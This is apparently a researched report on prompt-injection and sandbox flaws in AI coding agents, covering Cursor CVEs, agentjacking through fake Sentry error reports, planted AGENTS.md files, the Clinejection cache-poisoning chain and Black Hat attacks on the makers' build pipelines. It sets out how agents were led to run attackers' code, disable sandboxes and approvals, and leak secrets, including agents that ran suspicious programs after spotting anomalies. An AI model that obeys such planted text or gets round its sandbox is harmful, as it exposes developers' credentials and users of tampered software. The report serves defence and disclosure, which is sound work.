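In CVE-2026-50548, the model could specify a working folder for a command, and Cursor's sandbox then allowed writes to that folder even if it was outside the project. CVE-2026-50549 was in the code that checked where a file path really led. If the check failed with an error, Cursor used the unchecked path instead of refusing to write. With either flaw, planted text could lead the agent to overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, and later commands would run outside the sandbox. Hyrax reports that Cursor 3.0 fixed both flaws on 2 April 2026.

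Both have a severity score of 9.8, compared with 8.8 for CVE-2026-10591 in Kiro and 7.8 for the Copilot flaw, calculated from the ratings in its record. In all of these cases, an attacker can run commands with the developer's permissions. Much of the difference in scores comes from how the scorers classified the attacks. They treated the Copilot flaw as a local attack that needs some action by the user, whereas a score of 9.8 implies an attack over the network that needs none. But a Cursor user also has to ask for something that makes the agent read the attacker's text. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which editor is most dangerous.

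### Projects that run code without the model's help

Some projects can attack an assistant's user even if the model never follows a planted instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder when they first start it there. According to the official record for CVE-2025-59536, a bug in this step let a project run code before the user agreed to trust the folder. Settings in the project could start commands as Claude Code loaded. This was an ordinary programming error, like the Codex flaw that ran a branch name as a command. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.

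CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in Cursor, involved Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Git can run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as just before it saves a new version. An attacker could plant a hook, either by including it in the project or by getting Cursor's agent to write it, and the hook would run when the agent used a Git command. That command could be routine, so the model had no reason to refuse it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

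Git's settings can also specify commands to run. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents, four of which were still unpatched. Git normally leaves these settings out when it copies a project from a server, but a project sent as a complete folder, such as in an archive from a stranger, can include them.

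### Agentjacking: instructions in an error report

Attackers can also plant text outside the project, in error reports. Sentry collects these reports from websites and apps so developers can fix the problems. To let visitors' browsers send reports, a website includes a Sentry key called a DSN in its public code. The key allows sending reports but not reading them, so Sentry considers it safe to publish. However, anyone who copies the key can submit a false report.

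Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, describes an attack called "agentjacking". The attacker submits an error report containing a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer later asks a coding assistant to fix the open errors, the assistant fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, and the model receives the attacker's advice in the same format as Sentry's own. The advice is to run a software package that the attacker controls. The assistant runs the package with the developer's permissions, so the package can read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials on the machine.

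Tenet looked for organisations with a public key that would accept a false error report, and found 2,388. It then tested the attack and saw more than 100 agents act on the injected errors. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet got coding assistants to run its test code at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

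Not all of the 2,388 organisations are vulnerable in practice. Sentry is designed to accept reports from strangers, and the attack also needs a developer who has connected an assistant to it. Forkast adds that only 71 of the organisations are among the million most popular websites, so most probably have little traffic. The 100 or so successes are better evidence, because they involved agents at real organisations. The 85% figure combines several agents and doesn't show which resisted best. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

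Muncaster and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* both report that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. That instruction is hard to apply here because the developer connected Sentry and asked the agent to act on its reports, and nothing in the reports distinguishes Sentry's text from a stranger's.

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack, and Sentry added a content filter. A filter can block known wording, but an attacker can rephrase the advice. Requiring a login to submit reports would block strangers, but also the website's own visitors. Sentry's MCP server could mark which parts of a report came from outside, so that the harness could at least ask for approval before running a command found there.

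### An instruction file among the downloads

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had blocked an attempted attack on a customer by stopping a coding agent from installing a package known to be malicious. The agent was working in the customer's Downloads folder, where it had found an AGENTS.md file and followed its instructions. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

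A web page may have put the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Pages can start a download without user action and choose the file's name and contents, which makes Downloads "the one folder the web can write to on its own". Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tested such a page, built by Forever Security. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the user must then start an agent in that folder, for example to tidy it up. Forever Security demonstrated this route but has no evidence that the attacker used it.

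The file contained instructions for Codex to add a tool program to its settings, with a start command that installed the malicious package. It also contained instructions to open a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox turned off. Codex's settings apply to the whole machine, so the new program would also have started in later sessions in other folders.

Forever Security ran the file in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer, and says the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. According to David, most of these attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Even a successful installation might not have harmed this customer, because the file used a macOS program to start the installation, while David writes that the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers.

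To test Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own instruction file, designed to redirect the assistant's traffic to a server they controlled. This exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Claude Code could also read AGENTS.md files at the time of the attack on the customer. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that it had done so since September if a folder contained no CLAUDE.md.

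Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. The share may be lower among organisations in general, because the company sells monitoring for agents and its customers may use agents more than most.

OpenAI and Anthropic could guard against malicious instruction files, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to follow such files. A harness could check whether a browser had downloaded an instruction file and, if so, ask the user before adding it to the prompt. Forever Security itself points out that operating systems already require the user's approval before running a program from the internet.

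### "Friendly Fire": asking an assistant whether code is safe

Reviewing an unfamiliar library for security problems is awkward for an assistant because the task consists of reading suspicious files. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, tested this situation in 2026 with an attack it calls "Friendly Fire".

The researchers used Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran both assistants on Linux without add-ons or custom settings, in modes where an AI classifier decides which commands are safe to run without asking the user. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as safer alternatives to turning approval off completely.

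The library was a copy of geopy, a Python package that looks up geographical locations. The researchers added a malicious program and a script that started it. To make the program look legitimate, they also added the source code of a harmless program with a matching name. They then changed the README to recommend the script as a security check. Neither the README nor the script contained an obvious order to the model. The researchers then asked each assistant, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on the library.

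Both assistants inspected the files, accepted the malicious program as part of the review and ran it without asking the user. The attack was designed for Sonnet 4.6 but worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the program and its supposed source as files that didn't belong to the official library, and in others, Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match the source, but they ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, neither found one.

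This shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. The researchers also placed the files in the library themselves. A real attacker would have to publish a malicious library or compromise an existing one, as attackers have done with other packages. Cruder attempts can fail. When the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik planted an instruction to delete tests and code, Claude Code detected it and stopped.

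AI Now doubts that a sandbox is a sufficient defence, because sandboxes have flaws too. It cites two in Claude Code's sandbox, but its researchers didn't try to break out of a sandbox in their experiment.

Newer models have since replaced all four. By December 2026, Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most coding, with Sonnet 5.5 as the smaller option, and OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra. These newer models may resist this attack better. But AI Now also got other versions of the attack to work, including one that used instruction files, so resisting the published version wouldn't show that a model is safe from the others.

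### Is trusting a folder the user's decision?

Makers of coding assistants often treat trust in a folder as the user's decision. The assistant asks once, and if the user accepts a malicious project, the maker doesn't consider what follows a flaw in its product. AWS applied this position less strictly in *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). It fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-4295, but told users who couldn't update to avoid opening untrusted projects.

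There is a reasonable case for this position. Developers download projects to run them, and building or testing a project runs its code whether or not they use an assistant. No editor can reliably detect whether a stranger's build script is malicious. If users were never responsible, every malicious project would count as a vulnerability in every tool that could open it.

Asking users whether they trust a folder protects them only if the question comes before the danger, and in CVE-2025-59536 it came too late. Users also have to know what they are agreeing to. Fishbein's attack on Kiro could have worked even if the developer was in their own safe project, because the instructions came from a web page. A false error report in Sentry can also bring in instructions from outside the project. And a user who trusts the Downloads folder today has little way of knowing what files a browser will save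 there next week.

AWS hasn't always treated a user's agreement to trust a project as permission for it to run any code, either. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes a flaw in Kiro that let the name of a colour theme run code. The flaw worked only if the user had agreed to trust the project, but AWS still issued a CVE and fixed it. AWS was right to do so, because people who trust a project may expect its build script to run, but they don't expect a colour theme's name to run code.

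Makers have also turned down reports of attacks that didn't depend on the user trusting a folder. *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, by sarelta, describes how planted text could get Copilot's command-line version to download and run malware without approval. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". According to AI Now, "Friendly Fire" doesn't require the user to accept the folder-trust prompt either. It was outside the scope of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies.

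A trust prompt would make little sense in a security review, because the user wants the review to find out whether to trust the code. They need a way to let the assistant read a project without running anything in it, even though the assistant then couldn't test the code. A yes-or-no question about trusting the folder doesn't offer that option, and nobody is there to answer it when the same assistants run in build pipelines.

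## Cline: an issue title leads to a tampered software package

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software. On GitHub, a project stores the instructions for these jobs alongside its code, and GitHub starts a job in response to a trigger such as a code change, a new issue or a nightly schedule. Each job runs on a temporary machine and may receive some of the project's secrets, such as a token for publishing releases to the site that distributes the software.

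An agent can carry out one of the steps. A common use is triage, or sorting new issues. When someone files an issue, the agent reads it, looks at the relevant code, adds labels and perhaps writes a first reply. According to *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a search of GitHub in September 2026 returned about 30,300 job files that use Claude Code, 2,200 that use Codex and 1,600 that use Google's Gemini CLI.

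The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a triage job on 21 December 2025. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how anyone with a GitHub account could have used this job to reach the tokens for publishing Cline. Eight days after Khan published the finding, someone else released a tampered version of Cline.

### Why the triage and release jobs shared a cache

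Most software relies on packages written by others. Downloading them for every job is slow, so GitHub lets jobs save files in a cache, under a name called a key, and reuse them later. At about 2 a.m. UTC every night, a job published a test version of Cline. It looked for its packages in the cache under a key calculated from the operating system and the project's list of exact package versions.

Jobs that run on a project's main branch, including those that start when someone files an issue, share one cache. Cline had restricted its triage job to reading the code and editing issues. But GitHub explained in a discussion post that every job automatically received a separate credential for the cache, regardless of the permissions set for that job. The triage job could therefore write to the cache that the nightly release job loaded its packages from.

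Cache poisoning means planting harmful files in a cache so that a job with more permissions later loads and runs them. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing entry, but an attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the old entries to make room, then save new ones under the same keys. On 20 November 2025, GitHub switched from deleting excess entries once a day to deleting them as soon as a cache exceeded 10 gigabytes, which let an attacker complete the replacement in a single job run.

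### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Cline's triage job put the issue's title straight into the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, and Cline had set the job to run for any GitHub user. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

In Khan's attack, the title contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing the triage. The package's address looked like Cline's own repository but led to code in an outsider's copy of it. Cline is written for npm, the main package system for JavaScript. At the time, npm ran any installation script that a package contained, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script's commands before they ran.

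The script could poison the cache. When the nightly job loaded the poisoned packages, the attacker's code would run on a machine that held three publishing tokens, one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension.

These tokens were for test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher name for both. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline's test and ordinary versions were in the same package. The editor extension had more than five million installations, many of which would have updated automatically.

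### What Khan tested and what an attacker did

Khan tested the first step in a separate copy of Cline's repository, using a personal API key. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan did not poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens, and worked out the rest of the chain from the published job files and from experience with the same cache technique elsewhere.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. The only reply was an email with a ticket number.

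The test copy was public during part of this time, and an attacker seems to have found it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the real attack to an issue opened in Cline's own repository on 28 January (UTC). The issue's title closely followed the ones Khan had tested on 2 January. The account that opened it was named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L where GitHub has an i. Within about five minutes, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error", but Bargury recovered the original title from a public archive. Khan's blog post didn't appear until 9 February, so it can't have inspired this attack.

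The evidence for the next steps is less direct. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that matches the traces left by Cacheract, a public cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. A week later, somebody used Cline's npm token. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

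Bargury attributes both the issue and the tampered release to the same account with high confidence, but has direct evidence only for the issue. Bargury also thinks the account's owner was a bug hunter. This is plausible because the account had also tried to run commands through branch names, as in the Codex flaw, in a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for people looking for vulnerabilities. However, installing software on strangers' computers goes well beyond demonstrating a vulnerability.

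### A fix that missed one token

Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes of Khan's publication on 9 February. It also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organisation, but the page showed no active tokens.

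On 10 February, Khan told Cline about the anonymous claim of working credentials. Cline answered the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that users didn't need to do anything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30. It then revoked the right token. Since then, after replacing a credential, Cline has tested whether the old one still works.

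### What the tampered version installed

The only addition to version 2.3.0 was a script that installed the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found the program itself identical.

OpenClaw is legitimate software, and security companies disagreed about the danger of installing it this way. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes it as a persistent backdoor because its gateway runs in the background and restarts after a reboot. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that the script neither set up nor started the gateway. Without a running gateway, OpenClaw was just unwanted files on the disk. Likhith also mentions the flaw that let a web page take over OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's developers had fixed it in January, and the script fetched the latest version.

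The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that a breach like this is as serious as a breach can be. The rating is reasonable for what users received, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole every key on a developer's machine. If the attacker also took the marketplace tokens, they could have tampered with the much more widely used editor extension at any time until 9 February.

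### What 4,000 downloads means

The tampered version was the newest on npm for about eight hours, and Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated a blog headline that presented the number of downloads as the number of compromised machines.

npm counts every time it successfully sends out a package file. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, an explanation on its former blog, this includes build servers, sites that mirror all of npm, and robots that download every package for analysis. On the other hand, a company that keeps its own copy of a package can install it on many computers after one download.

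The 4,000 figure is also close to Cline's normal download rate. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours. People and automated systems therefore probably downloaded the tampered version in their usual proportions, but nobody has published those proportions.

The attack affected some computers. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). There is no evidence that the attacker could control those computers, so "compromised" may be too strong a word.

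### Where one change would have broken the chain

Other projects have also let strangers' text into jobs like Cline's. Wang, Hou and colleagues scanned 13,392 job files that use AI and judged 496 of them exploitable after checking by hand (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). In 86.5% of these, the attacker's text could enter through an issue's title or body. In most of the 496, a later script used the model's answer without checking it, which is a different weakness from Cline's. In 103, the text could steer the model or agent directly. In August 2026, researchers also demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own build pipelines.

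Removing the shell from Cline's triage agent would have stopped Khan's attack at the first step. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needs. Isbarov and colleagues tested tool restrictions on agents that review pull requests. Without defences, all nine of their attacks worked. With restricted tools, the four that stole credentials failed, but the four that corrupted the agent's review and the one that ran up its owner's AI bill still succeeded. The restriction also broke one of five legitimate tasks, which needed a shell, though an agent that only sorts issues would lose less.

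A different model might have ignored the title, but relying on that would have been a weaker safeguard. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 resisted all four attacks planted in issues or pull requests, whereas Cline's Opus 4.5 had obeyed Khan every time. However, those attacks were worded differently from Khan's, and Isbarov and colleagues ran each only five times. Sonnet and Haiku also failed to resist malicious instructions that the researchers put in a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code treats as coming from the project's owner. The newer Opus 4.7 resisted both kinds of attack.

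Separate caches would have confined the attacker to the triage job, which held an Anthropic API key but no publishing tokens. Cline's ordinary release job already worked without a cache, and the nightly one could have too, though it would have taken a few minutes longer. GitHub has since changed the default for everyone. Jobs that outsiders can start may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, as GitHub announced on 26 June in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Cline could also have published its test versions under a separate name, with tokens that couldn't release the ordinary version.

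Short-lived credentials would have made the stolen token useless by 17 February. With npm's trusted publishing, a release job proves its identity to npm and receives a credential that soon expires. Plate notes that Cline was already using this system when the tampered version came out, but apparently hadn't turned off publishing with the old kind of token.

Trusted publishing doesn't help if the attacker's code runs inside the release job, because the code can request a credential there and use it immediately. This happened to TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that attackers poisoned TanStack's build cache, obtained short-lived credentials and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. One remedy is staged publishing, which npm introduced as an option the same month. It holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with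 a second login factor (GitHub, 2026).

Cline could have responded faster without any new technology. It had 27 days between Khan's report and the attacker's issue, and the eventual fix took half an hour. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". Khan could also have reduced the risk by keeping the test copy private. Even after the theft, Cline could have prevented the tampered release by deleting the right npm token on 9 February.

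npm has since closed off both of the installation features that the attack used. Version 12, which Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, dates to 8 July, doesn't run packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. The Hacker News (2026) adds that it also refuses packages fetched directly from a Git repository by default. The first change would have stopped version 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw. Either would have blocked the package in Khan's test, though an agent with a shell can run an attacker's code in other ways.

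Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new release. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the tampered version 14 minutes after it appeared. Since July, GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has waited at least three days before proposing a new version of a package, except for security fixes.

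## Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own build pipelines

Cline's developers used another company's agent to sort their issues, and the companies that make the best-known coding agents run similar jobs themselves. At the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed how a stranger could attack agents in repositories run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), the attacker needed only a GitHub account and no privileges in the repository, and began by opening an issue.

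Meged, whose company builds AI agents for security testing, picked these repositories so that nobody could blame an inexperienced customer. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that all three were running default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the same mistake in all three, where one part of the software labels something safe and a later part relies on that label to do something more powerful than the first part checked for.

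### Claude Code: a harmless option that started a program

Anthropic publishes a GitHub action (a ready-made step for build pipelines) that runs Claude Code. In one mode, people start the agent by mentioning @claude in an issue. Nobody is there to answer approval prompts, so Anthropic approved some tools in advance, including file tools and some Git commands.

Anthropic put shell commands through 23 checks for signs of command injection, such as suspicious punctuation. Meged got past them with a Git option whose value is the name of a program. The checks treated the name as ordinary text, but Git ran the program. An attacker could therefore use a single GitHub issue to run code on the machine and steal the job's secrets, including its GitHub token and Anthropic API key.

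The checks may all have worked as designed, but their designers assumed that a command without suspicious punctuation couldn't start a second program. Trail of Bits had exploited the same assumption to break into three other agents in 2025.

Anthropic then removed most shell commands from the action's defaults. But Claude Code also had a built-in list of more than 40 commands that could run without approval because they only read data. A second, shorter list limited some of them to the project folder. Meged found a command that was on the first list but not the second, so it could read any file on the machine. Anthropic first replied that it had never meant this limit as a security barrier, but that it would be interested to hear of a way to steal data. Meged found one through a reporting feature that published the agent's results on the job's summary page, and Anthropic closed it.

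The agent could still read the secrets, so Meged looked for another way to get them out. Claude Code's web tool normally asks before fetching a page, but it fetched pages from about 98 well-known sites without asking. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including an attacker's, and overrode any tool restrictions the job's owner had set. Hugging Face shows download counts publicly, so an attacker could steer the agent towards particular pages and work out a secret from the counts.

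Every request for a web page sends some information out, even if only the choice of page, but the web tool's designers had treated fetching a page as a way to bring information in. A site's good reputation is also a poor reason to trust all of its pages when strangers write most of them.

Anthropic fixed this leak in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it medium, with a CVSS score of 6.0, because it seriously harms confidentiality but doesn't affect integrity or availability. The record covers only the leak through Hugging Face, so the score doesn't reflect the code execution that Meged achieved first.

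Other researchers were finding gaps in the same action. On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose a job's secrets when the agent read untrusted text. Claude Code could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool didn't have the same protection. Version 2.1.128 blocked access to the files concerned. GMO Flatt Security found that the mode that responds to @claude checked that the request came from a person's account rather than an automated one, but the action's other mode didn't. It gives Anthropic's own triage job, which used the action, as an example of a job that an attacker could start and feed with untrusted text.

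### Gemini CLI: trusted before the sandbox started

Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent. Google ran it on every new issue in its repository, no matter who opened the issue, in a mode that approved all tool calls automatically. As precautions, Google allowed the agent only a short list of shell commands and removed the secrets from the environment where those commands ran.

Aikido explains that the list wasn't enforced in the automatic mode, so the agent could run shell commands that the owner hadn't meant to allow. According to Meged, the harness checked the list when it registered the tools but not when a command ran. The second precaution failed because the secrets were still in the main program's environment. That program ran on the same machine as the commands it started, and the operating system let those commands read its environment.

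CVE-2026-12537 is a different weakness in Gemini CLI, which normally asks users whether they trust a folder before it loads the folder's settings. Nobody can answer in a build pipeline, so earlier versions trusted the folder automatically, Mondoo explains. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reports that a settings file planted there could then run commands on the machine before the sandbox had started.

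An issue contains only text, so an attacker can't use one to plant this file. They would more likely submit a pull request containing the file to a project whose pipeline opens proposed changes in Gemini CLI. Meged's attack through an issue used the faulty command list instead. Several summaries miss this distinction and link CVE-2026-12537 to the issue attack, probably because Google announced both weaknesses in one advisory.

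OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of that advisory, dates it to 24 April and gives the pair the maximum severity score of 10.0. INCIBE's record of the CVE, published two months later, lists 10.0 under version 4.0 of the scoring system but 7.8 under version 3. The lower score is typical of an attack that starts on the victim's own machine, which fits the settings file once it is in place but doesn't account for a stranger sending it over the internet.

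### Codex: instructions left for the next agent

OpenAI's job for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read and classified the issue. An ordinary program checked the classification, and then the second run, which had a GitHub token, labelled the issue.

The first pass read strangers' text, had no token and was meant to have no tools. The second pass had the token and received only a checked classification from the first. But the first pass could still write to the folder they shared, so an attacker's issue could make it create an AGENTS.md instruction file there while returning a normal classification that passed the check. The second pass then loaded the attacker's text as if the project's owner had written it.

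Here one agent wrote the instruction file for another, whereas the file in the Downloads folder had come from outside. OpenAI had checked the answer that the first pass was supposed to pass on, but not the folder, which also carried over to the second pass.

Sources differ on how long the instructions lasted. Security Arsenal writes that the attack hijacked the next scheduled run, while Underhill and Witts describe a later stage of the same workflow. The second account fits the design better, because on GitHub's temporary machines the file would normally disappear when the job ended. It could last much longer on a developer's laptop or on a server that keeps its folders between jobs.

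The result at OpenAI also differed from the other two. At Anthropic and Google, the attacker's code ran on the machine, where it could read any secret and use any network connection available to the job without relying further on the model. At OpenAI, the attacker gained influence over an agent. The second pass still had to follow the planted instructions, and its tools and token limited what it could do. SC Media lists code execution, credential theft and changes to repositories as results of the research as a whole, which makes the three attacks sound more alike than they were.

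Persistence can still be more useful to a patient attacker. The planted text starts in an issue, which a harness can treat as suspicious, and ends up in a file that the harness treats as the owner's instructions. Precautions that apply only to issues no longer cover it. If an agent that later reads the file has a shell, the text may also lead to code execution.

### Three kinds of repair

Anthropic released three patches over about three months. Each one closed the route Meged had just reported, and Meged got around the first two. Users got the fixes by updating.

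From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI no longer trusts a folder automatically when it runs without a user to ask. Google also tightened the list of permitted commands. Owners of build pipelines have to update the GitHub action as well, to version 0.1.22. Google called this a breaking change because some existing jobs might stop working until their owners adjusted them. The change forces owners to decide whether they trust the folder. LangChain had avoided this sort of disruption by making LangGraph's strict mode optional.

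OpenAI split its job in two, gave each part a fresh copy of the code and made the agent's sandbox read-only. It also documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities "have been patched", but ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) says Codex users need to change their workflows because no product update makes those changes for them. OpenAI's changes protected its own repository from this attack, but another project that runs two passes in one folder could remain vulnerable even with the newest version of Codex.

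### "Comment and Control"

The makers had received a similar warning in April 2026, when Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

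The name plays on "command and control", the term for a server from which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Guan's attack didn't need one. An attacker wrote instructions in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment on GitHub, the agent followed them, and the stolen secrets came back through GitHub too. In one test, Gemini CLI publicly posted its own API key, according to a copy of Guan's write-up on ThreatCluster. GitHub, which had the most protection, removed secrets from the agent's environment, scanned its output for them and restricted its network traffic, but Guan got past all three measures.

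Not every project that used one of these agents was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of a project. According to a press report reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, many AI integrations use a different trigger that does supply the secrets, because the agent needs an API key to work. Attackers could also get in through comments or existing collaborators.

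Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan's team $100, according to the same report. Google paid $1,337. Both sums are small for flaws that could expose a project's credentials, and far below the $10,000 that Microsoft paid Check Point. Companies set rewards by product and programme scope as well as severity, but a researcher who expects $100 for a critical flaw has little financial reason to look for another.

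The lack of public warnings probably did more harm. Claw Times reports that all three companies paid bounties but none issued a CVE or a security advisory. Guan told The Register that users might therefore never learn they were vulnerable. Warnings matter especially in build pipelines, where owners often pin a tool to one version so that updates can't break their releases. The makers were more open about the later findings, and CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-12537 appeared in June.

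### Who answers for a copied configuration?

Projects often start from a maker's example when they add an agent to their pipeline, and many never change it. Meged told the conference that "you inherit every assumption that the developer made for you" and advised users to read a product's defaults instead of its documentation. ThreatCluster reports more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, a small number compared with the tens of thousands of job files that use these agents. A similar configuration isn't always exploitable, because that also depends on the job's secrets and on who can start the job. But an attack on a popular project can harm everyone who installs it, as happened with Cline.

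The makers have a partial defence. Anthropic warned of prompt injection in the documentation for its GitHub action and admitted that attackers could get around the action's filtering of hidden text. Owners also choose some of the riskiest settings themselves. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions*, on an earlier set of findings called PromptPwnd, mentions options that open Claude and Codex jobs to every GitHub user. An owner has to turn these on, as Cline's developers did. The makers also can't know which secrets a customer will put in the same job.

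That defence is weak for anything the maker recommends. On 18 August, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described how an attacker who got in through an issue in Gemini CLI's repository could have taken a cloud credential that the job kept in an unencrypted file. The attacker could have used it to act as the job's cloud account, then used that account's excessive permissions to impersonate other accounts and edit almost anything in the Google Cloud project.

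Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, so the direct damage would have been limited. But the excessive permission came from the setup script that Google supplied with its official GitHub action and recommended to users. Anyone who had followed the instructions could have the same permission in a project that held real data.

Owners can also take a precaution that the harness fails to enforce. In September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users can pin a plugin to one exact version so that its author can't later replace it with something harmful. The flaw let the owner of a plugin's repository swap in malicious code anyway, without the user clicking anything.

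Responsibility should therefore depend on who made the decision. An owner who opens a job to strangers and gives it publishing tokens has made a choice the maker can't undo. If the choice was a default in the product, the maker should fix it for everyone, not just document it. The makers' own engineers had run these defaults on public repositories without noticing the problem, so it is unreasonable to expect a volunteer maintainer to find it.

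### Attacks outside the laboratory

Meged's attacks were demonstrations. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* states that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings came out. However, Microsoft had seen attempts of the same general kind. It began its own research after seeing prompt injections in public repositories that used agents from several makers. Microsoft doesn't say in the published summary whether any succeeded.

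Attackers were also interested in build pipelines well before August. An account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Opus 4.5, targeted several organisations, including Datadog, a software monitoring company. Between 27 February and 2 March, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories belonging to six organisations.

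A larger campaign followed less than a month after the conference. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report on findings by the security company Radware. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each post contained a hidden shell command. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases but couldn't tell whether the attacker had changed any code.

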